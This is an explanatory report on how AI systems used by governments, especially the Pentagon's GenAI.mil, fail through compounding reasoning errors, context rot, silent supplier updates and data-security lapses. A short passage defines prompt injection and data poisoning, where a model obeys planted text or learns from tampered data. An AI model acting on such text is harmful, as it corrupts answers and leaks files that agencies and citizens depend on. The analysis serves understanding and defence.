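# AI reasoning and data security failures in government: how they happen, what they cost and what guards against them

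## What do governments use AI for, and what counts as a failure?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, search records, summarise medical files, match faces, look for fraud and plan military operations. These uses can fail in two ways. An AI system can help produce a wrong conclusion that an official then acts on, or its use can expose, corrupt or block access to data that the government has a duty to protect. Both have happened in fields where a mistake can deprive someone of their income, liberty or life.

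### From drafting to acting

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and responds by producing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. A user types a request, often with documents attached, and the model generates its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. It does not look answers up unless developers add a search step. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, a database or a command line to take actions in several steps. For example, a chatbot can explain a travel claim form, while an agent with the right access can fill it in and submit it.

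A data-fusion system combines satellite images, sensor readings, databases and written reports into one picture that analysts can search. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software and had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. Language models now run inside it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, describes Maven's military users comparing ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's models for quality and speed.

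How much an error matters depends a good deal on where the system enters the decision. Much of the everyday use is drafting. Service members interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, in December 2025, mentioned awards packages, emails, memoranda, performance reviews and orders. A draft is at least open to inspection, since the whole product is on the page. A summary is harder to check, because the reader sees what the model kept and would have to go back to the originals to find what it dropped. "Summarization of Clinical Data" is among the uses that the US Department of Veterans Affairs lists as high-impact, according to GovExec (2026). (High-impact AI is the federal label for uses whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety.)

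Ranking and matching go further because they determine which cases a person looks at, and no one may ever look at those at the bottom of the list. The FBI's facial recognition and biometric matching are examples. AI can also make recommendations. Michael said in June 2026 that military staff still draw up target lists "independent of AI", but that AI could advise on when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). Finally, some systems take action themselves. Another high-impact entry from Veterans Affairs is titled "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", which suggests software that responds to what it detects without waiting for a person.

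### How far use has spread

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, went live on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials said the portal had 1.2 million users in April, 1.5 million in June and 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of about three million.

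The starting point usually given is 80,000, which counts everyone in the department who used generative AI of any kind, including models that military laboratories had built themselves, so it is not a count of GenAI.mil's first users. Michael dated the figure to December 2025, but James Mazol, another senior research official, dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.

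The later figures are imprecise too. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". Mazol estimated in September that about half a million did, and that the rest of the 1.7 million had used the platform at some point. Graham (2026), published a day or so later, is headlined *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so either the 1.7 million was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

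Staff have also built some 100,000 agents on the platform in about two weeks, according to an official in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, from April 2026. By 1 May the department was claiming "hundreds of thousands". Yet in September an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that it could not connect to other software or work inside an inbox, and that they could not build agents on it. Many of these "agents" are probably saved instructions with some files attached, useful for repetitive paperwork but unable to do much outside the portal. If so, the number is better evidence of enthusiasm than of how much authority the department has given to software.

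Most military work is unclassified and involves many documents, including those for personnel matters, logistics and contracting, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Policy research is also moving onto GenAI.mil. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), began moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the platform.

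Civilian agencies instead list their "use cases", meaning separate applications of AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the 2025 federal inventory has 3,611 use cases across 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's total. Health and Human Services has the most with 447, ahead of NASA with 425 and Veterans Affairs with 367, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. The FBI had 50 uses, nine of them high-impact, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

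Other governments set different limits on AI. Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, says in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that "We do not use AI to process claims" and reserves final decisions for people. However, the agency does use AI or automation in compliance and fraud detection, so such a system may still pick out a claimant for investigation.

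### Impact Levels and the classified networks

An American military AI system's Impact Level, a rating for cloud services, determines what data the system may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the scheme, and its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) defines each level by how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if it lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The four levels are not numbered consecutively because DISA merged the old levels 1 and 3 into the ones above them, as Rice (2018) explains in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*.

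| Impact Level | What the service may hold | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but protected by law or policy | NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
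| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Secret network |

GenAI.mil's three model families are cleared for level 5, the highest level for unclassified data. Officials and reporters also mention a level 7, but DISA's guide doesn't include one and refers customers who need a cloud above Secret to the intelligence agencies. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes level 7 only as supporting "highly restricted data".

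Approval takes two steps. DISA first judges whether a cloud service is secure enough for a given level. An official responsible for the mission then accepts the remaining risk of putting its data there. Neither step measures whether a model's answers are right, so a chatbot approved for level 5 may keep a logistics file secure but still misread it.

The models are now moving onto more sensitive networks. On 1 May 2026 the department, which also calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put AI on its level 6 and 7 networks. Its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, promised help with "warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". Mazol said in September that frontier models would go onto the Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict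 information even more tightly.

Language models were on classified systems before any of this, and Anthropic's were the first. The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Michael estimates that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by mid-September.

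### Two families of failure

A reasoning failure is a wrong or unsupported conclusion that an AI system produces, or that officials reach by relying on such a system. Reasoning deterioration is a narrower term, meaning that a system's conclusions are less often correct than they were earlier, on shorter tasks, or with better data. Errors by a system that has always performed poorly therefore count as reasoning failures but not as deterioration.

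Michael gave the example of staff loading a year's papers into GenAI.mil and getting a draft report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. If the report contains a false figure, the model may have made it up, which is called a fabrication (or often a hallucination). Or the model may have correctly copied the figure from a paper that was right two years ago but is now out of date. This is stale data, a fault in the inputs that a better model would probably not fix. Whoever signed the report may also have trusted the draft without opening the papers. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The false figure looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common, so it matters to ask which part of the process went wrong, for instance in the case of the school that US forces struck at Minab in Iran.

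People were already worried about all three weaknesses when GenAI.mil began. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the platform drew by default on stored copies of web pages, which was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Google pointed to a document on how it curates the index and did not answer specific questions. Users could switch this default off, but nobody had trained them to look for the setting. By June 2026 about 50,000 people had signed up for training, or about one for every 30 users. Staff also have less time for checking. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, described a team that had lost staff but still owed Congress a report, and wrote it with GenAI.mil. Glassman said the team thought it was their best in five years. That may be true, but some of the time the tool saves is time people used to spend reading the source material.

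Data security failures are failures of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same three headings DISA uses for its levels. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who should not have it. Staff can cause this by pasting a file into a public chatbot, a form of data spillage, which is the movement of protected information into a system not cleared to hold it. Outsiders can also cause it, as in the breach of a Medicare portal. Integrity fails when someone alters data without authority, and availability fails when people cannot get to a system or its data when they need to. Depending on a single model can put availability at risk even without an attacker, and Michael said after the break with Anthropic that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one.

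Reasoning failures and security failures overlap. Data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from or consults, is a breach of integrity that leads to bad reasoning. Prompt injection, which is text in a document or web page that an AI system wrongly obeys as an instruction, can corrupt an answer or leak a file. A reasoning error can also cause a security failure. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that uses AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The department has a real problem to solve, described in a memo as "dysfunction" caused by outdated procedures. But if such a system classifies a document too low and nobody catches the mistake, people without the right clearance could see it.

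### Why the state is a special case

Businesses use the same models and make the same mistakes, but government deserves separate treatment, partly because citizens cannot switch to another provider. A bank notices when customers misled by its chatbot leave, but a welfare agency loses nothing when its system gets a person's case wrong, because that person has no other agency to go to. Appeals and courts are supposed to hold agencies to account in place of competition, but they depend on people realising that something went wrong, and often on their knowing that software was involved.

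Scale also matters. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms the people in one caseload, but an AI system that applies the rule wrongly does so in every office at once. If a hypothetical agency handles half a million claims, a fault that affects one in 200 produces 2,500 wrong decisions. A uniform error is easier to trace than the scattered mistakes of many clerks, and engineers can correct it everywhere in one go, but only if somebody is looking for it.

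Few outsiders can examine how defence and intelligence agencies use AI. The Office of Senator Warren, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), complained that the department was not telling Congress and the public how it used its new classified tools. Secrecy is often justified, since publishing how a targeting system works would help the people it targets. But it also means that the people who usually get mistakes corrected, such as journalists, outside researchers and those affected, mostly cannot see them.

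Some harms also have no remedy. An agency cannot give back months someone wrongly spent in detention or make a leaked list of informants secret again. It can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, though the money may come too late to pay the rent. Private hospitals can do irreversible harm too, and some companies are effectively monopolies, so government differs from the private sector in degree. The difference is greatest where a single system combines all of these features, as a military system can.

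### What the evidence can support

Almost everything known about these failures comes from people who had a reason to expose them, such as claimants who sued, officials who talked to reporters, auditors, and researchers running tests. Errors that nobody noticed are missing, as are the many times the systems worked. A documented incident therefore shows that a certain failure can happen, and often how it happens, but not how frequent it is.

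Judging government AI fairly requires its error rates, which few agencies publish. Services Australia promises monitoring in its statement but gives no results. Glassman did not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all of GenAI.mil's efficiency gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with word processors. A fair judgment would also need the error rates of the people or procedures that the AI replaced, which agencies seldom measured either.

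The official inventories are less informative than their size suggests. They count applications, so a tool used by ten people counts the same as one that handles every veteran's medical record. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting requirements, and the Justice Department says it has withheld some information from its inventory. Agencies also faced an April 2026 deadline to bring certain high-impact uses into line with minimum risk practices or stop them. FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around the deadline, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of those changes may have corrected honest mistakes, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a use that lost the label had become safer.

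## Why does an AI system's reasoning get worse during a long task?

A long task gives an AI system more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it. The task also fills the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, with old instructions, search results and the model's own earlier answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from the number of steps and how much from the accumulated text. Reasoning can deteriorate within a single task even though the model doesn't change, so this problem is different from a supplier changing a model without telling its users.

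### The arithmetic of many steps

An agent's per-step reliability, r, is the probability that it gets one step of a task right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the agent gets two steps right with probability r × r, and three with probability r × r × r. A task with a horizon of H steps, all of which must be right, therefore succeeds with probability r^H.

A hypothetical agency uses an agent to assess benefit claims in 40 steps, such as reading the payslips, converting a weekly wage into a monthly one, working out the size of the household and looking up the threshold for that size. If the agent makes a mistake in one step in 100 (r = 0.99), it gets 0.99^40, or 67 per cent, of claims right. With r = 0.999, it gets 96 per cent right. The agency can find the r it needs by taking the 40th root of its target. For a target of 95 per cent, r has to be 0.95^(1/40), or about 0.9987, which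 allows one mistake in every 780 steps.

| Per-step reliability | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% | under 1% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Checking each step can greatly reduce errors. Suppose the agency's software tests every step as the agent finishes it, catches nine errors in ten, and has the agent correct them. The error rate falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, and the share of correct claims rises from 67 to 96 per cent. A check on the finished claim that also caught nine wrong results in ten would let slightly fewer errors through, about 33 per 1,000 claims instead of 39. But it would send back roughly 300 claims for someone to redo, and it would be harder to build, since a payment based on the wrong household size can look normal. Both calculations assume that the check doesn't make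 the same mistakes as the agent. If both use the same out-of-date threshold, the check will miss that error every time, and adding more checks that use the same threshold won't help.

On real tasks, an agent does better than the formula r^H if it notices and repairs its own mistakes. It also does better if its mistakes cluster in a few difficult claims, because ten errors in one claim still spoil only that claim. It does worse if one mistake makes the next more likely.

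It is also unclear what counts as a step. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, distinguish a task's work, the number of operations, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent must read one result before choosing the next command. They audited 734 tasks from six collections used to test or train agents. Of the computer-generated tasks that a model could solve, 94 per cent needed three turns or fewer, although the developers of some collections had advertised averages of 12 to 16. They also found that deeper tasks had lower pass rates, even after allowing for the amount of work. If an agent can fill all 200 boxes on a form from one record, an agency that tests it on that form may therefore learn little about how it handles a claim in which each answer determines the next question.

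### Measuring the decay

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) set out to measure how reasoning declines over a long task, using nine models and 10,664 runs. Six are open models with about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The other three, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are small commercial models.

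The model performs four kinds of task. In Ledger, it updates several account balances through a series of transactions and then reports one of them. In Refchain, it follows a variable through a string of reassignments, with irrelevant ones mixed in. In Cipher, it applies edits to a short piece of text in a fixed order. ToolQA is the only task in which the model works as an agent. It follows a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect each link, and it can't plan the route in advance because each link reveals only the next one. A program holds the correct answers, so the scores don't depend on anyone's judgement.

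Mittal fitted three shapes of curve to each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The r^H curve fitted best in 28. In the rest, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped suddenly. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model: accuracy fell fastest in Cipher, where one wrong edit ruins all the later ones, and slowest in Refchain. The results for ToolQA were the worst of all:

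| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
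| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models never failed at two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16. Qwen2.5 72B was still perfect at four steps, so a test that ended there would have missed its later failures. The formula r^H was too optimistic for this task, the only one that resembles an agent's work. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded 87 per cent of the time at eight steps. If r were constant, it would have succeeded about 76 per cent of the time at 16, but it managed only 13 per cent.

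The table is also based on few runs. Every value is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each cell probably represents about 15 attempts. Two successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 4 to 38 per cent. Chance may explain why Qwen2.5 7B appears to do better at 16 steps than at four.

In Mittal's longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and an agent that had gone wrong rarely recovered. Mittal infers that the risk of a new mistake rises as the run goes on. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that early mistakes carry forward. If a model gets a balance wrong at step 5, the balances it derives from that one at steps 6, 7 and 8 are wrong as well, even if it makes no further mistake. Average accuracy would then fall during a run even if the risk of a new mistake stayed constant. In 21 per cent of runs, the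 model also produced a reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action, which isn't really a failure of reasoning. This happened more often in long runs.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, provides better evidence that a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave models both the plan and the knowledge that a task required, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, and models made more errors when their context already contained their own errors. Making the models larger didn't eliminate this effect, but letting them reason at length before answering reduced it.

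Mittal's most quotable figures are the least reliable. The paper gives an average r of 0.61 and projects success rates of 42 per cent for tasks of eight steps and 24 per cent for tasks of 100 steps. But an r of 0.61 would give a success rate of only about 2 per cent at eight steps. No single r gives both projections, since 42 per cent at eight steps requires an r of 0.90 and 24 per cent at 100 steps requires 0.99. Mittal doesn't show the calculation. My best guess is that the paper averages r^H over all the combinations of model and task, which can give a very different result from r^H for the average r. For example, a task with an r of 1 and a task with an r of 0.22 have an average r of 0.61, but their average success rate at eight steps is 50 per cent, all of it from the easy task. If Mittal did average in this way, the 24 per cent describes a mixture of tasks that the models almost never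 fail and tasks that they almost always fail, and wouldn't tell an agency what to expect from any particular agent.

### Is it the steps or the accumulated text?

Developers often shorten an agent's history to save money or to keep old material from distracting it. Mittal tested this on Ledger, Refchain and Cipher by presenting the same problems in three ways. The model received either one instruction per turn with the full history, one instruction per turn with a shortened history, or all the instructions in a single message.

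Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent with the full history and by half with the shortened history. Success in the single-message runs fell about as fast as with the full history, but started lower. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context, and warns developers that cutting the history is likely to backfire.

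The warning is reasonable, but the conclusion is too strong. These problems had at most 32 short operations, which take up very little of a modern context window, so the experiment could hardly have detected harm that starts after tens of thousands of words. Shortening the history may also have removed information the model still needed.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, gave a very small model 64 unrelated multiplications to do in a row, so a wrong answer to one didn't make the next one wrong. When the model kept its entire history, it got 46.9 per cent of them right overall and fewer than 5 per cent of the last ones. The score rose to 74.0 per cent when software cut the history every 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and kept only the question and the last 256 tokens. It reached 82.2 per cent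 when a second model, trained for the purpose, summarised the earlier work, and 87.5 per cent when a program stated exactly which problems were done. Compounding errors can't explain the decline, so the long text itself must have caused it, at least in a model of this size.

Researchers call this effect context rot, and earlier work had found something similar in ordinary conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. When a user revealed the instructions over several turns instead of all at once, performance fell by 39 per cent on average. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to answer too early, guess missing details, and then stick to those guesses. Repeating everything the user had said so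 far at each turn helped only a little, raising GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when it had all the instructions from the start. The models in that study are now well out of date, but later work has also found models building on their own premature answers.

Models can also stop long web searches too early. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models with context windows of 200,000 tokens or more. As searches grew longer, the models more often reported that they couldn't find an answer, or gave a wrong one while admitting doubts in their reasoning, long before the window was full. This was a common way to fail even on questions that the models usually got right. On one test, 58.2 per cent of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way, and prompting it to keep searching only reduced the figure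 to 57.8 per cent.

Replacing the history with a summary, which developers call compaction, worked better, raising GLM-4.7's accuracy on that test from 33.8 to 49.0 per cent. But 41.6 per cent of its runs reached a limit without producing any answer, up from none. Part of the gain came from more searching, as the average number of tool calls more than doubled.

The timing of a summary also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, had a small model summarise its work on competition mathematics at fixed intervals. After a summary, its answer went from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so about 40 per cent of the changes were for the worse. Results improved when the model followed a short set of rules to summarise after finishing part of a problem and not in the middle of a derivation. On web searches, the same approach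 scored 5 to 9 points higher than not summarising and cost 30 to 70 per cent less.

In some tasks, a system can safely discard very little of its history. In Fang, Wang and colleagues' *AgentLongBench* (2026), agents solve puzzles in which any earlier clue may be necessary, with histories of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell markedly beyond 256,000 tokens, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 out of 100 even at 2 million. Models mostly did worse with add-on memory systems, which store extracts from the history and retrieve them later, than without them. Fang and colleagues think these systems lost necessary clues.

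Cutting the history helps when it removes clutter and hurts when it removes something a later step depends on, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Almost all the multiplications are clutter once the model has answered them, whereas every transaction in Ledger is needed later. A benefits claim contains both kinds of information, because the agent no longer needs the steps it took to find the payslip but still needs the claimant's earnings.

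### Wrong answers that stay consistent

An agent should do much better with a short record that is known to be correct if the contents of its history matter more than the length. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this with 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory volumes and project milestones. Every turn changed something and asked a question with an exact answer. The model saw either the whole conversation or only the current message and an accurate, program-written summary of where things stood.

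When given the whole conversation, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B fell from about 60 per cent accuracy in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20. This happened even in conversations where the questions didn't get harder. When the models were given an accurate summary instead, their accuracy across all turns was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary shortened the context, removed the model's earlier mistakes and supplied the correct state all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most. A smaller experiment by Şenol suggests that a model's own earlier replies cause some of the decline. On 48 mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 69 per cent when given its earlier replies and 90 per cent when given only the user's messages.

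Little of this decline showed, which should worry an agency most. Between the first five turns and the last 20, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Over the same period its consistency, meaning how often repeated answers to the same question agreed, fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, and the similarity of its explanations rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that starts from the wrong balance can do the rest of the calculation correctly and in the same way every time. An office that asked its system each question three times and accepted the majority answer would therefore have had little warning of the decline.

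Automatic alarms did poorly too, even when they had access to the correct answers. In Şenol's simulations, the smallest drop in accuracy that an alarm could reliably detect when monitoring a single conversation was about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced this to 20 points. An agency with thousands of similar cases could pool many more, but it would learn that something was wrong with the system before it knew which claims were affected.

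The step-by-step check in the benefits example therefore has to compare the agent's work with something outside the conversation, such as the wage in an employer's tax filing or a total that ordinary software has recalculated. Mittal recommends checking individual steps because a monitor that checks only final results can't detect a failing run until it has failed. Şenol recommends keeping the state of a task in a verified store and sending it to the model with each request. This is practical for benefits, where the agency already has a case file, but much harder for an intelligence assessment, where the state consists partly of judgements that no program can verify.

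### How the strongest models do now

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, and newer ones can work through more steps before their reasoning gets worse. Şenol left out Gemma 4 31B because even the test's hardest questions were too easy for it. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does far better on tasks that require reasoning in sequence, including chains of look-ups, even without writing out its reasoning. ToolQA is also a chain of look-ups, so a collapse within 16 steps probably doesn't predict how Astra would perform.

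The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. It doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended. In METR's original study of March 2025, the best models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026, *Beyond the Leaderboard*). By early 2026 the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a margin of uncertainty from 5.3 to 66 hours.

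METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By the formula, an agent has to halve its error rate per step to double the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. Improvements that look tiny on a single step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

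Agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

AI agents still struggle with long chains of dependent steps in unfamiliar surroundings. After their audit, Huang and colleagues built their own set of 105 tasks in real software, most of them with six segments. Each segment contains at least one step where the usual method fails, and the agent can find this out only by trying it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 47 per cent of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44 per cent and the weakest of the six models 17 per cent. Sonnet passed an average of 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and the weakest model passed 74 per cent. Compounded over six segments, those rates give completion rates of about 47 per cent and 16 per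 cent.

These figures match r^H almost exactly only because the researchers calculated the averages in a way that guarantees it. The figures illustrate how small differences compound, but they don't show that r stays constant. Sonnet's successful runs took about 38 turns, so its result is roughly what an agent with an r of 0.98 would achieve in the 40-step benefits case. A routine claim would probably go better, because the tasks are deliberately awkward and the researchers didn't test the strongest models.

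AI models are improving more slowly at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

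A 50 per cent success rate would also be useless for deciding benefit claims, and horizons shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. When METR's figures for GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the human working time, a constant r would have put the 80 per cent horizon at about 44 minutes.

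The difference probably arises because some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. For an agency, this is better than an even chance of failure on every claim, provided it can tell in advance which claims the model handles reliably. Rerunning a failed claim will often produce another failure.

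An agency would most want to know how long a task an agent can complete 99 times out of 100. METR doesn't publish this figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For GPT-5, the simple formula would give a length of about two minutes. METR expects that horizons at high reliability have grown at a similar rate to those at lower reliability, but it hasn't measured them.

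## How can a system already in use get worse without anyone noticing?

Most agencies rent the AI systems they approve. The model runs on a supplier's computers, the agency's software sends requests to a model name, and the supplier can change the model behind that name. If the answers get worse, the software keeps running. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance* that ordinary monitoring records whether a request went through and how long it took, so it counts a fluent wrong answer as a success. Unlike the decline within one long task, this decline can build up over months and affect even the shortest requests.

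### One name, many systems

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways a supplier can change a system. In product drift, the supplier replaces or withdraws the model behind a name. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses didn't indicate the switch. In version drift, the model stays the same but the supplier changes how it is delivered, such as its safety filters, default settings or hardware. Either kind is a silent update if the supplier doesn't tell users.

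Version drift can do more damage. Suppliers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested compressed versions of open models on more than 20,000 questions. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits instead of 16 cut its accuracy from 42.4 to 40.7 per cent, while one 8-bit version showed no measurable loss. The 4-bit version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B fell from 57 to 18 per cent. The researchers suspect a bug in the software that ran it, because the same files did much better in another program. An agency could therefore verify that it had the right model file and still get much worse answers.

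A system can also become less accurate because the cases it handles change, even when none of its data is stale. Suppose a benefits assistant is right about 98 per cent of claimants with one steady employer and 80 per cent of those with irregular earnings. If irregular earners go from a tenth of claimants to four-tenths, overall accuracy falls from 96 to 91 per cent. Rerunning the original test would still give 96 per cent.

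### What laboratories found when users complained

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic began investigating late that month and found three bugs. According to its September report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Another bug put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes stopped the model from considering the most probable next word. Engineers exposed this bug when they removed an older workaround that had been hiding it, because they believed they had fixed the cause.

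The averages understate what some users experienced. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so a few people got consistently bad service while most noticed nothing. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. A government customer would probably impose tighter limits, which would protect its data but make such a fault harder to diagnose.

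Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three deliberate changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It told users, but most left the new setting alone. It reversed the change on 7 April.
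- On 26 March, it tried to save money by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write shorter replies. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days later.

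These changes didn't affect customers whose own software called the models through Anthropic's API, the interface for other programs. An agency that bought the packaged product would have received all three.

Complaints about a system don't always trace back to one large fault. OpenAI investigated reports that its coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team found no single major cause, but did find smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction.

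All these accounts come from companies describing their own failures after users had noticed something. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53 per cent of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. That figure is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, since one researcher assembled the collection, and it can't include failures that nobody found.

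### What suppliers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine model developers to see whether an outsider could tell when a model had changed.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Publish release notes | 8 |
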